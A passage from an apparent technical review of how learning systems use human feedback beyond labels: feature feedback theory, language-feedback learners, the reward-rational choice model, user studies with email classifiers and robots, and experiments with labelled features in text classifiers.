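With two labels, going from 100 topics to 10,000 less than doubles this, provided the number of useful topics stays the same. The result also requires that highlighted words do not keep pointing to the wrong topics and that annotators do not keep overlooking the right ones. Occasional ambiguity does no harm, because wrong associations that differ each time never build up a high count.

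Poulis and Dasgupta also analyse classifiers that add up weighted features. Training normally penalises large weights to prevent overfitting, and their method reduces the penalty on features a person has named. If the relevant features account for 1 per cent of the squared length of a typical document's feature vector, dividing the penalty on them by 100 shrinks the main term in the upper bound on the classifier's error by a factor of about 7. Without feature feedback, the same reduction would take about 50 times as many labelled documents. The calculation assumes the person names exactly the relevant features, and it concerns a worst-case bound, so the saving in practice could be much smaller.

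A feature may also be useful without predicting a label. Many striped animals are not zebras, but stripes separate a zebra from a horse. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) builds a protocol on such distinctions. For example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water. The learner then narrows its rule for horse-like animals to exclude anything that lives in water.

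If the animals fall into m groups, and a single feature separates any two groups with different labels, the learner makes at most m² mistakes. This is because each mistake adds one condition to a rule, there are at most m rules, and no rule needs more than m conditions. The bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which could be infinite. The method learns concepts of the form "(this and this) or (that and that)", which are computationally hard to learn from labels alone.

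These results assume a teacher who never errs. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows k exceptions, such as the platypus, on which the teacher may say anything. It also proves that any algorithm can be forced to make on the order of m² mistakes, even with a perfect teacher. With ten groups (m = 10) and five exceptions (k = 5), its upper bound is 915 mistakes if the exceptions can all mislead in the same way. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) lowers this bound to m(m − 1) + mk, which is 140 here.

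One of the NIPS 2018 reviewers objected that the protocol seems to leave all the work of building the model to the user. The demonstration in Dasgupta and colleagues' paper partly supports this. On a dataset of 101 animals, a simulated teacher corrected 14 mistakes, and the finished rules contained exactly 14 conditions, all of them the teacher's. The learner did the bookkeeping and chose which animal to cite. The protocol may still be worthwhile, since naming one difference at a time is far easier than writing a complete set of rules.

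### When a person explains in words

Xu and colleagues examine when free text works better than a reward. Their learner tries an action and receives a comment on it, but never sees the reward. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each a complete description of the task, and discards those that conflict with the comments. For this to work, the set must include the true description, and the learner must be able to determine what rewards each description implies and whether a comment contradicts it. The comments may be noisy, but in the long run they must fit the true description at least as well as any false one.

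Their main example is a problem whose solution has L steps, with S possibilities at each step. The difficulty of learning depends on what the feedback reveals:

| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows as | With 10 steps and 5 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 9,765,625 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 10 |
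| The full solution | constant | 1 |

The figures in the last column are orders of magnitude. The gap between the first two rows depends on the reward being all-or-nothing. If the reward were the number of correct steps, a learner could vary one step at a time and finish in about 40 attempts without any language feedback. In theory, language feedback has its largest advantage over scores when the scores give no partial credit.

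Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure of difficulty, learning from language is no harder than learning from rewards if the comments let the learner tell apart any two descriptions that imply different rewards. The comment "The article gives no date for the vote" helps the learner do this, but "Interesting summary" probably doesn't. If all comments were like the second, a plain score would be better feedback.

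Their algorithm, HELiX, has a weaker limit on regret than coactive learning does. Halving the average regret can take 16 times as many rounds, instead of four times as many, because the proof assumes little about how the learner checks comments. A more specific form of check restores the faster rate. The measure of difficulty can also be too high. It can be infinite when a comment gives the best action but no information about rewards, even though the learner only has to take that action.

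In practice, a language model has to stand in for the perfect checker. Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose several hypotheses and score actions under each, and this version of HELiX did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper. They acknowledge that it is uncertain whether language models propose plausible hypotheses or score them fairly. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) depends less on the model's accuracy because it treats what the model extracts from a comment as a proposal to test. In a film-recommendation task, its method succeeded in 73 per cent of cases within 20 attempts, against at most 42 per cent for prompting methods. It tolerated misread comments as long as it could reliably detect false proposals. All these experiments used controlled environments, so they test how well the learner interprets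 feedback more than how well people explain.

### Feedback as a choice among options

In every one of these channels, a person does one thing when they could have done another. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this to describe all of them with one model. The learner needs to know the options the person was choosing from, and what behaviour each option stands for. It then assumes that

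P(person chooses option c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r) over all the options

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and a very large β means that they always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Switching a robot off becomes a choice between its stopping now and its carrying on. An instruction becomes a choice among sentences, each standing for all the behaviour consistent with it.

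The model lets us compare types of feedback on the same task. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by crossing a rug or going round it. If a person says they prefer the path round the rug, the learner can rule out every reward function that favours crossing, but it learns nothing about the goal, since both paths end there. A demonstration reveals more, because the person could also have shown a path that never reached the goal. Jeon and colleagues had a learner choose the type of feedback it expected to be most informative. In their test environments, it was best to ask for demonstrations at first, when the learner knew little, and for comparisons later, to refine what it had learned.

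Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal assumption about someone whose choices are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best. That makes it a sensible default, but doesn't show that people choose this way. Comparisons offer one direct check, because if the formula is right, the odds must multiply as in the example of summaries A, B and C.

The formula also has a problem with near-identical options. If a reviewer finds two corrections equally good, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If a third is added that differs from the first only by a comma, each gets one third, so the second correction's probability falls. A real reviewer would presumably still see two ideas and be equally likely to choose either. Comparisons avoid this problem because they have only two options, whereas edits and sentences can have many near-copies.

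The learner can also be wrong about which options the reviewer considered. Suppose that leaving the bridge summary alone is worth 1, deleting the date is worth 2 and rewriting the whole summary is worth 4. With β = 1, a reviewer who considers only the first two options deletes the date 73 per cent of the time, while one who also considers rewriting deletes it 11 per cent of the time. If the reviewer never thought of rewriting but the learner assumes they did, the learner will treat the deletion as evidence that a rewrite would have been little better. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for all channels whose options the learner cannot observe.

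The formula can fit some odd behaviour. Studies that Jeon and colleagues cite found that people reward and punish a robot according to how it performs relative to their expectations, and the model handles this by comparing what the robot did with what the person expected. But the learner usually can't observe the expectation either, and a model this flexible is hard to prove wrong.

Consistent mistakes do the most damage, because the formula treats every departure from a person's true preferences as random, and random errors average out. If the labellers of 2019 did use copying as a quick test of accuracy, their errors consistently favoured copying. A learner using this formula would wrongly infer that they preferred copying itself, with more confidence after each comparison. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a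 designer could have written by hand.

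## Studies of people teaching learning systems

These theoretical results all depend on assumptions about how people give feedback. From the mid-2000s, researchers in human–computer interaction and robotics watched people teach learning systems. People offered far more than labels, but following their advice sometimes made the systems perform worse.

### What people wrote on printed emails

In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues gave printed emails and pens to 13 students with no computer science background. The 122 emails belonged to an employee of the energy company Enron, who had sorted them into four folders: Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News. Each printout showed the folder a classifier had predicted and an explanation of the prediction. Some explanations gave a rule, such as filing everything from a certain sender under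 Resumé. Others listed words that counted for or against the folder, or showed the most similar email from the training data. The students thought aloud during three 15-minute blocks and could write or say whatever they liked. The researchers used paper because people criticise a rough mock-up more freely than something that looks finished.

Amershi and colleagues put the yield at about 500 pieces of feedback. The exact count was 499 remarks, but these include praise (19 per cent), signs of understanding (17 per cent) and confusion (8 per cent). The complaints and proposals among them contained 331 suggestions for the learner:

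| Suggestion | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or drop a word | Use "changes" and "policy" as signs of Enron News | 175 | 53% |
| Change how much a word counts | Rank "payroll" above "year" | 39 | 12% |
| Read the text differently | Recognise different forms of the same word | 34 | 10% |
| Combine words | Treat a first and last name as a unit | 17 | 5% |
| Use relations between messages or people | File a reply with the message it answers | 14 | 4% |
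| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | Allow "not" in rules | 52 | 16% |

About two-thirds of the suggestions concerned which words matter and how much. This may reflect the explanations as much as the students, because every explanation pointed to words or senders visible in the email. The word lists prompted 69 per cent of the suggestions about weights, and the similar emails prompted 63 per cent of those about combinations.

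The researchers estimated that existing algorithms could use roughly half of the suggestions. Of all the suggestions, 27 per cent required only knowledge of English that a program could get from large text collections or dictionaries. Another 24 per cent relied on common sense, such as knowing that "qualifications" is a good sign of a job application. The rest required facts about Enron or kinds of learning for which no general method existed. A few complaints were misdirected. For example, one student objected that "points" was the only keyword in an explanation, but the classifier had used all the words in the message, so the fault was in the explanation, which left most of them out.

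Students overruled the classifier on 28 per cent of emails, and the employee who owned the emails agreed with them about four times out of five. On another 22 per cent of emails, he disagreed with both the student and the classifier. The students were sorting a stranger's emails, so these figures probably understate how well people could correct a program that sorts their own.

### The same advice, two methods, opposite results

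The paper study could not show whether the students' advice would help a learning system, so Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, fed the students' chosen words into a naive Bayes classifier. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on the students' corrected folders alone. They used 50 training emails, 11 emails from the student sessions and 371 test emails, all from the Personal and Enron News folders.

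Their first method turned the advice into constraints on the classifier. It deleted words the student rejected. It required words the student promoted to count in favour of the folder, and to predict it at least as well as the ten most informative words the student had not chosen. The constraints lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average when students gave advice in response to word lists, and by about 3 points when they gave it in response to similar emails. Students often proposed obvious words, such as "enron" for Enron News, which the classifier had already learned. In other cases, the constraints forced the classifier's remaining weights to poor values.

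The second method, *user co-training*, treats the student's words as a small classifier. The program looks for unsorted emails that contain many of the student's words for one folder and few for the other, and it also uses the main classifier's confidence. It adds the ten clearest cases to the training data, as if the student had labelled them. Because the advice reaches the main classifier as examples, other words in those emails can also gain or lose weight.

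User co-training raised average accuracy from 64 to 77 per cent when word lists prompted the advice, and it helped 11 of the 13 students. When similar emails prompted the advice, the average rose only from 64 to 68 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and the accuracy of one student's classifier fell from 65 to 30 per cent.

The 77 per cent accuracy is only slightly better than the 76 per cent a program would have scored by filing every test email in Personal, where 283 of the 371 belonged. The gains were also largest where the classifier trained on labels alone had done worst. The students' words clearly helped a badly trained classifier recover, but the results are weak evidence that it learned from them to tell the folders apart. The comparison between the methods is more useful, because the same words from the same people lowered accuracy under one method and raised it under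 the other. A poor result with feature labels therefore need not mean that the people gave poor advice.

### Keywords in a working email program

By then, some of the same researchers had tried user co-training with live users. For *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008), Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues built an email program that let people add a keyword, delete one or increase its weight, and then see the predicted folders change. They gave 43 students 40 minutes to work through up to 50 emails. Data corruption destroyed 13 of the logs, so the accuracy results cover 30 people.

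The researchers tested each resulting classifier on 1,051 other emails. They compared it with a baseline trained on the correct folders for the emails the student had filed, without keywords. Keyword feedback beat this baseline for 60 per cent of participants. The largest improvement was 54 per cent and the largest drop was 46 per cent. Keyword feedback also beat training on the student's own folder choices for 60 per cent of participants, though not the same group. The students' folder choices matched those of the original owners only 64 per cent of the time, so their labels also contained many errors.

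The learner may have caused some of these swings. The researchers took one participant's baseline classifier and added correctly labelled emails one at a time, without keywords. Its accuracy fluctuated wildly until it had about 70 examples, and at the 51st it began to misfile almost every email from one folder. Every other participant's classifier went through a similar unstable period. The program started with 50 labelled emails, so the students began teaching it while it was still unstable.

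The program highlighted an email in red when its predicted folder changed, and early on a small adjustment to one keyword could turn most of the inbox red. Twelve participants complained about this "wall of red", while 16 complained that the program learned too little from their feedback. Of the 43 participants, 31 commented on keywords, and many of them found it hard to think of words that fitted only one folder. Some wanted to enter phrases or write rules instead.

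People who took longer between emails ended up with more accurate classifiers, but this correlation doesn't show that slowing everybody down would help. There is better evidence for letting people withdraw feedback, which seven participants requested even though the program had an undo button. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment with CueFlik, a program that learns to classify images from examples. In the same amount of time, people who could undo labels and return to earlier versions of the model trained better final models than people who couldn't.

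### Rewards for things that had not happened yet

Robotics researchers asked whether people use a feedback channel as its designer intended. Reinforcement learning normally treats a reward as an evaluation of what the learner has just done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, examined whether people's rewards fit this assumption.

Amershi and colleagues describe a later experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in which people trained a simulated agent to bake a cake. They dragged the mouse in one direction for a positive reward and in the other for a negative one, and a longer drag gave a larger reward. They could also attach a reward to an object. The instructions said that people could not tell the agent what to do next, but they used object rewards to try to do so, for instance by rewarding an empty bowl when the agent was in a position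 to pick it up. A standard learner would credit that reward to the agent's last action, such as putting down a spoon, although the teacher meant "now take the bowl". When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and the algorithm to accept such guidance, the agent learned significantly better.

They also found that people give more positive than negative rewards. Knox and Stone later confirmed this bias and showed that it can teach an agent to avoid its goal. In one of their tasks, people taught a simulated frog to reach water, which ended the episode. If the teacher gives an average of +1 per step to encourage the frog, reaching the water in five steps earns 5, while wandering for fifty steps earns 50, so a frog that maximises its total reward learns to stay away from the water. A common remedy was to make the agent value only immediate reward, until Knox and Stone designed an algorithm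 that could learn from long-term human reward. Comparisons prevent this bias because every preferred output is paired with a rejected one.

People who can teach in several ways do not rely on evaluation alone. In a 2011 experiment by Kaochar and colleagues, people could teach missions to a simulated drone through demonstrations, examples of a concept or feedback, and could test what it had learned at any time. Nobody taught only by feedback, and people generally used it after another method. Demonstrations also came before comparisons in InstructGPT's training and in the simulations by Jeon and colleagues.

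A hidden experimenter produced the drone's responses. *Challenges to decoding the intention behind natural instruction* used the same technique with 44 untrained people, who could freely mix ways of teaching a simulated robot a complex task. Such experiments show how people would like to teach a student that understands them, but not how much of that teaching a real learner could use.

### Too many questions

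In active learning, the system chooses which examples to ask the person about, usually those it is least certain about. This reduces the number of labels it needs, but the method assumes that the person will keep answering. Cakmak and colleagues tested this assumption in 2010 with people who taught concepts to a robot by example. Amershi and colleagues report that the robot learned faster when it asked all the questions than when the teachers chose all the examples. But the teachers found the constant questions annoying, and some said that they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. Guillory and Bilmes reported similar reactions to a film recommender that asked its users questions.

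Cakmak and colleagues also tried two compromises. In one, the robot asked a question only under certain conditions, for example when the teacher's own examples were not very informative. In the other, it waited until the teacher asked whether it had any questions. The robot learned as fast in both versions as when it asked constantly, and teachers preferred both to either extreme. Of the two, they preferred the second, which let them decide when the robot could ask.

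The review gives no participant numbers for these experiments on rewards, drones and questions. They show that the habits exist, but not how common they are. Annoyance may matter less in language-model training, where companies pay contractors to answer the same kind of question for hours. The contractors keep working, though they may not be attentive. In a product meant to learn from its users, annoyance could reduce both the amount and the quality of the feedback.

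### Edits that reach further than people can see

Kulesza and colleagues (2011) built the classifier with the adjustable bar graph, which let people ask why it had put a message in one class and not another. Most participants significantly improved its accuracy, but Amershi and colleagues report that all of them ran into barriers. People found it hard to choose among thousands of words and to understand why changing one word altered predictions for messages that seemed unrelated.

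A feature label can help or harm a classifier, depending on how carefully the person chooses it, because the classifier applies a word's weight to every message that contains the word. Suppose someone sees "thanks" in a misfiled job application and raises the word's weight for the "résumés" folder. If 300 of 1,000 emails contain "thanks", the edit pushes all 300 towards that folder, although the person was thinking about only one.

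*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) cites two other experiments in which users' feedback lowered a system's performance. Ahn and colleagues (2007) studied a news system that let readers see and edit its profile of their interests. Tongshuang Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied people who selected features for a classifier that labels the sentiment of a text.

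Some richer controls don't require users to choose among thousands of words. For example, ManiMatrix, built by Kapoor and colleagues (2010), shows how often a classifier confuses each class with each other class. The user clicks to make one kind of mistake rarer, and the program shows which other mistakes become more or less common. A user can thus tell a spam filter that losing a real email is worse than letting spam through. Amershi and colleagues report that novices could adjust a classifier this way quickly and effectively.

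Vig and colleagues (2011) added critiques to the film site MovieLens, so that users could ask for a film like the recommended one "but less violent". In their user study, 89 per cent of participants liked the feature and 79 per cent wanted the site to keep it. These figures measure satisfaction, not whether the site modelled users' tastes more accurately. Participants also worked with a short list of familiar tags rather than the internal weights of a classifier.

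Teaching can change the teacher's goal as well. Fiebrink and colleagues studied music students who used a program called Wekinator to turn gestures into sounds. Some adjusted their goals to fit what the program could do. A professional cellist who trained it to recognise her bowing discovered that she bowed less precisely than she had thought. The email experiments measured accuracy against folders that somebody else had chosen years before, so they could not detect such changes.

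### Explanations with and without a way to answer

If people struggle to correct a classifier because they can't see how it works, explaining it should help. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) called this approach *explanatory debugging* and built it into a program named EluciDebug. The program showed which words had influenced a prediction and how much of the data belonged to each class. Users could then correct the prediction or give feature feedback by saying which words were important. According to Smith-Renner and colleagues, people who used EluciDebug understood it better and corrected more of its mistakes than people who used a version without explanations or feature feedback. Because that version lacked both, it's unclear from this comparison whether the explanations or the feature feedback led to the better results.

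Smith-Renner and colleagues varied explanations and feedback separately in two online experiments with 180 crowdworkers each. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a naive Bayes classifier had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". Half of the participants saw the three words that had influenced each prediction most. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the class, and a third named the three most useful words in each email and the class they indicated. The classifier's accuracy was 76.5 per cent in the first experiment and 94.4 per cent in the second.

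With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while giving either kind of feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting, so the worst combination was an explanation with no way to give feedback. The researchers had expected explanations to frustrate people because they couldn't fix the errors they saw, but the written comments suggest they were frustrated because the explanations revealed how poor the classifier was. With the better classifier, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration.

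Based on the second experiment, the researchers also advised against asking for detailed feedback without showing an explanation, but the evidence for this is fairly thin. In the follow-up tests on trust, the only significant difference was between people who named words without seeing an explanation and people who had neither explanations nor feedback. The tests did not establish that an explanation would have restored the first group's trust.

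After each experiment, the researchers used the feedback to update the classifier:

| Starting accuracy | After 20 labels | After about 60 words |
|---|---|---|
| 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Feature feedback gave the larger gain both times, but participants supplied three words for every label, so these figures do not show which kind of feedback helps more for the same effort. The weaker classifier had plenty of room to improve because it had learned from only 16 emails, while the better one had learned from 200. The task was also unusually easy for people, who sorted more than 90 per cent of the emails correctly and said "not sure" for nearly all the rest.

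Explanations made almost no difference to these gains (accuracy with and without them differed by less than 0.2 percentage points), but they did influence which words people chose. With the weaker classifier, 28 per cent of the words from people who saw explanations were among the classifier's own top three, against 21 per cent for people who didn't. With the better classifier, the figures were 52 and 40 per cent. If someone names a word only because the classifier highlighted it, the learner may count the same evidence twice, once from its training data and once from the person. The update increased a named word's weight by 20 per cent whatever the person's reason for choosing it. Any double counting did not visibly reduce accuracy in this experiment.

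People had high expectations of the classifier. In the first experiment, 53 per cent of those who could give no feedback still thought it would now correctly sort an email it had got wrong earlier. Naming words raised expectations further. In the second experiment, some participants called their own feedback inadequate. Most of them had only been able to confirm or correct labels. One pointed out that telling the classifier it was wrong would hardly help if nobody knew how it had made the mistake.

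The researchers held back every update until the sessions were over, so none of these participants saw their feedback take effect. This kept opinions about giving feedback separate from opinions about the results. It also prevented what happened to the 2008 email users, whose whole inbox turned red after they changed one keyword.

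## Experiments with labelled features in text classifiers

Stumpf and colleagues fed the same students' keywords to an email classifier in two ways, one of which lowered its accuracy while the other raised it. Other researchers looked for better ways to use feature labels, mostly working with standard collections of news articles, newsgroup posts and reviews. They also timed the labelling to find out whether someone with only a few minutes should label words or documents.

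### Making a named feature larger

*Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) used support vector machines (SVMs). A linear SVM gives each feature a weight, adds up a document's weighted features plus a constant, and puts the document in the positive class if the total is above zero. Many sets of weights may separate the training examples. In its simplest form, the SVM picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares that still give every positive example a total of at least 1 and every negative example at most −1.

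When a person says that a word is relevant, the program multiplies that word's value by 10 in every document and retrains the SVM. Raghavan and colleagues illustrate this with two features and two documents, a positive one with the values (1, 2) and a negative one with the values (2, 1). The SVM's weights are (−1, 1), so both features count equally, and the documents' totals are 1 and −1.

Now suppose a person marks feature 1 as relevant. The documents become (10, 2) and (20, 1). With only two examples, the weights are twice the difference between them, divided by the squared length of that difference:

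w = 2 × (−10, 1) / 101 ≈ (−0.198, 0.020)

The first weight is ten times the size of the second. But each original unit of feature 1 now counts as ten, so it moves the total by 1.98, against 0.02 for a unit of feature 2. In the original units, the ratio is 100 to 1. (The paper prints the rescaled weights with the opposite signs, which would give the negative document the higher total.)

This happens because a feature that is ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, and that smaller weight adds only a hundredth as much to the sum of squared weights. Multiplying a feature by 10 is therefore the same as dividing the penalty on its weight by 100. Poulis and Dasgupta later analysed this kind of reduced penalty.

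The person says only that a word matters, not which class it indicates, which makes the question easier to answer. The SVM learns the sign of the word's weight from the labelled documents, so if the first few happen to suggest the wrong class, rescaling magnifies the mistake. Words that nobody marks keep their original values, so the SVM can still use a good word that the person overlooked.

### What people recognised, and how quickly

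Raghavan and colleagues tested whether people can pick out the words that are useful for classifying documents. They ranked the words and short phrases in each collection by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word appears helps predict a document's class. Then they mixed the top 20 with words from much further down the list and showed them one at a time to eight people, six of them graduate students. The five tasks included telling baseball posts from hockey posts and finding news about company earnings.

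Participants took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document, so labelling 50 documents would take about 12 minutes. They recognised 65 per cent of the top 20 words, while a learner trained on 50 labelled documents identified 38 per cent. The participants had an easier task, though, because they saw a list that contained all 20 words, while the learner had to find them among tens of thousands of candidates.

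The researchers then replayed these answers in a simulation. The learner started with two labelled documents. In each round it selected the document it was least certain about for labelling and presented ten words, and the program rescaled any the participant had marked as relevant. The table gives results without and with this word feedback. F1 combines precision (the share of documents assigned to a topic that belong there) with recall (the share of the topic's documents that the classifier finds). Efficiency measures how fast the classifier improves over the first 42 documents. It is 0 if choosing documents actively works no better than choosing at random, and 1 if the classifier performs as well throughout as one trained on 1,000 random documents.

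| Task | F1 after 7 documents | F1 after 22 documents | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.70 | 0.29 → 0.54 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.10 → 0.36 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.18 → 0.40 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 → 0.60 | 0.08 → 0.58 | 0.11 → 0.62 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.51 → 0.72 |
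| Ten news events (TDT), average | 0.09 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

The hurricane task had the largest gain. "Storm" and "damage" appear in reports about many hurricanes, but "Mitch" appears in 42 per cent of the documents about Hurricane Mitch and in none of those about Hurricane George. Anyone who knows the topic can name that word immediately.

The last row includes a loss of efficiency. Its ten events come from the Topic Detection and Tracking (TDT) collection, which is full of errors from speech recognition and machine translation. The program used the words in the collection's own topic descriptions instead of words judged by participants. F1 was still higher after 7 and 22 documents, so this loss probably came later, when the classifier might have done better without the extra emphasis on those words.

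The table also compares results at equal numbers of labelled documents, without counting the time spent judging words. Getting from two documents to seven took five rounds, in which a person could have judged up to 50 words. At 2.8 seconds each, judging 50 words takes as long as labelling ten more documents. The F1 of 0.73 on earnings may therefore have taken about as long as labelling 17 documents, and labels alone reached 0.80 after 22, so it isn't clear that word feedback saved any time on that task. It clearly did for Hurricane Mitch, where labels alone had reached only 0.08 after 22 documents.

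Raghavan and Allan (2007), in *An InterActive Algorithm For Asking And Incorporating Feature Feedback*, compared word feedback with document labels at roughly equal effort, treating five word judgements as equivalent to one document label. A simulated teacher gave one learner labels for 12 documents and judgements on up to 100 words, and gave another labels for 32 documents. The learner with word feedback scored higher on three of four collections (for example, 0.65 against 0.57 on Reuters news) and lower on the fourth, a larger Reuters collection called RCV1 (0.23 against 0.26).

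Part of this improvement came from using the words in more ways. On the first Reuters collection, F1 after 12 documents was 0.52 with labels alone and 0.55 with rescaling. It was 0.59 when, instead of rescaling, the program treated unlabelled documents that resembled a person's list of words as provisional examples, and 0.65 when it combined both methods with a third. People's answers worked nearly as well as the simulated teacher's. On 60 TDT topics, F1 was 0.34 with the simulated teacher's words, 0.32 with those of a paid annotator who studied political science, and 0.29 with those of the other annotator, who was one of the paper's authors.

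### A target for the average prediction

Generalized expectation (GE) also uses unlabelled text, but it doesn't have to assign individual documents to classes. *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data* (Mann and McCallum, 2010) describes GE as favouring models that match certain expectations on unlabelled data. For example, an expert might expect at least 70 per cent of documents containing "ice" to be about ice hockey rather than baseball (McCallum, Mann and Druck, 2007, *Generalized Expectation Criteria*).

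Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, applied this to document classifiers. Suppose a person says that "puck" indicates hockey. The program turns this into a target distribution q that gives 0.9 to hockey and 0.1 to baseball. It then runs the classifier on every unlabelled document that contains "puck" and averages the predictions to get a distribution p. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the same kind of measure that keeps a language model close to its starting point in RLHF:

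D(q‖p) = sum over classes of q(class) × ln(q(class) / p(class))

If the average prediction is 60 per cent hockey, the penalty is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. At 80 per cent it is 0.04, and at 90 per cent it is zero. At 99 per cent it rises to 0.14, because the average is above the 90 per cent target. The penalty applies only to the average, so the classifier can still label an individual post that mentions a puck as baseball.

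Training minimises the sum of these penalties over all the labelled words, plus a penalty on the squares of the weights. This second penalty leads the classifier to give weight to unlabelled words that appear with labelled ones. If "goal" and "puck" always appeared together in the training documents, a weight of 2 on "puck" alone would have the same effect on those documents as a weight of 1 on each word. But the sum of squares is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training gives both words some weight. The classifier can then recognise a hockey post that contains "goal" but not "puck".

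McCallum and colleagues argue that stating expectations is safer than changing weights by hand, because training keeps the weights in balance with each other. But stating expectations doesn't protect against a badly chosen word. If someone labels "thanks" as a sign of a job application, training will push the classifier towards predicting that about 90 per cent of emails containing "thanks" are job applications.

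### Ten minutes of words against ten minutes of examples

In the 2008 experiments with human annotators, Druck and colleagues found that labelling a word was 3.7 times as fast as labelling a document. On posts about IBM and Mac computers, one minute of labelling words produced a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents produced one with 77 per cent.

In *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009) studied two tasks where labelling examples takes even longer. In the first, the model assigned each word of an apartment advert to a field such as rent, contact or utilities. In the second, it divided research references into fields such as author and title. Both tasks used models that label every token in a sequence, so anyone labelling a whole advert had to mark every word.

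Here the targets were simpler. The labels a person gives a feature share the probability equally, and all other labels get zero. "Call" with the label "contact" has a target of 1 for contact, while "included" with the labels "utilities" and "features" has a target of one half for each. The program compares this target with the model's average prediction over all the places where the word occurs. When the target is a single label, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the average probability the model gives that label, so an average of 0.5 for "contact" gives a penalty of 0.69. "Call" doesn't always belong to the contact details, but the zeros let the program skip some of the computation, and Druck and colleagues report no significant effect on final accuracy.

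They timed people in preliminary trials and used the averages in a simulation: four seconds to label a feature, two seconds to skip one and 0.7 seconds to label a token. At an average of about 115 tokens per advert, ten minutes is enough for roughly seven adverts or 150 features. These were the results after ten simulated minutes:

| What the teacher labelled, and how the program used it | Accuracy on adverts | Accuracy on references |
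|---|---|---|
| Whole examples the learner was least certain about | 57.9% | 83.2% |
| Features chosen at random, with GE | 64.8% | 83.7% |
| Features chosen for uncertainty and frequency, with GE | 74.6% | 88.1% |
| Features chosen the same way, but used to label tokens directly | 60.8% | 66.2% |

The first row is the best result from labelling examples. That method also learned from unlabelled text, and Druck and colleagues tuned one of its settings on the test data, which gave it an advantage. On references, labelling random features with GE did barely better than labelling whole examples, so most of the gain there came from asking about the right features. The method in the last row turned feature labels directly into token labels. This wasted much of their value and did far worse on references than labelling whole examples, which again shows how much depends on the method.

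The simulated teacher knew the true labels and skipped any feature that didn't point clearly to a few of them. Only three real people took part, one labelling adverts and two labelling references, for ten minutes with each method. All three trained better models by labelling features. They worked in two-minute rounds and waited an average of four to six minutes while GE retrained the model, which is too long for people to see the effect of a label while they still remember why they gave it.

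### Words first, then documents

*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes DUALIST, a program designed to be fast enough for live use. Documents to label appear on the left of the screen, and a column of suggested words for each class appears on the right. People can click on a suggested word or type their own. The program retrains only when they press a button. It could have retrained after every click, but people found it frustrating when a word they were about to label moved or disappeared.

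DUALIST uses a naive Bayes classifier in which every word starts with one imaginary occurrence in each class. Clicking "inning" in the baseball column adds 50 more imaginary occurrences of the word to the baseball class. The program uses these imaginary counts to make provisional predictions for the unlabelled documents, then counts all the words again, giving unlabelled documents a tenth of the weight of labelled ones.

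Settles compared DUALIST's method with GE, using ten program-chosen words per class and no labelled documents. DUALIST's method was more accurate on all eight collections and about 40 times faster. But the comparison may understate GE's accuracy. In Settles's test, GE scored about 50 per cent on telling Mac posts from PC posts, no better than chance, although Druck and colleagues had reached 80 per cent on a very similar task after a minute of human labelling. With more than 30 words per class, GE was often more accurate than DUALIST's method.

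Five members of Settles's research group then used DUALIST for six minutes at a time on three collections: university web pages, newsgroup posts about science, and film reviews. Labelling both words and documents gave consistently better results than labelling documents alone in 13 of 15 trials. On average, labelling a suggested word took 3.2 seconds, typing in a new one 5.9 seconds, and labelling a document 10.8 seconds.

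The two exceptions had different causes. One person labelled only four words for the film reviews, typing them all in and ignoring the program's suggestions. Another found words for course pages easier to judge than words for other university pages, and 71 per cent of his word labels were for that class, which led the classifier to predict "course" too often. Even then, the results were no worse than with document labels alone. All five participants were the researcher's colleagues, so other people might make such mistakes more often.

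People spent most of the first three minutes labelling words and most of the last three labelling documents, though nobody had told them to. Settles suggests they switched because they had run out of obvious words.

### Why the gain shrinks

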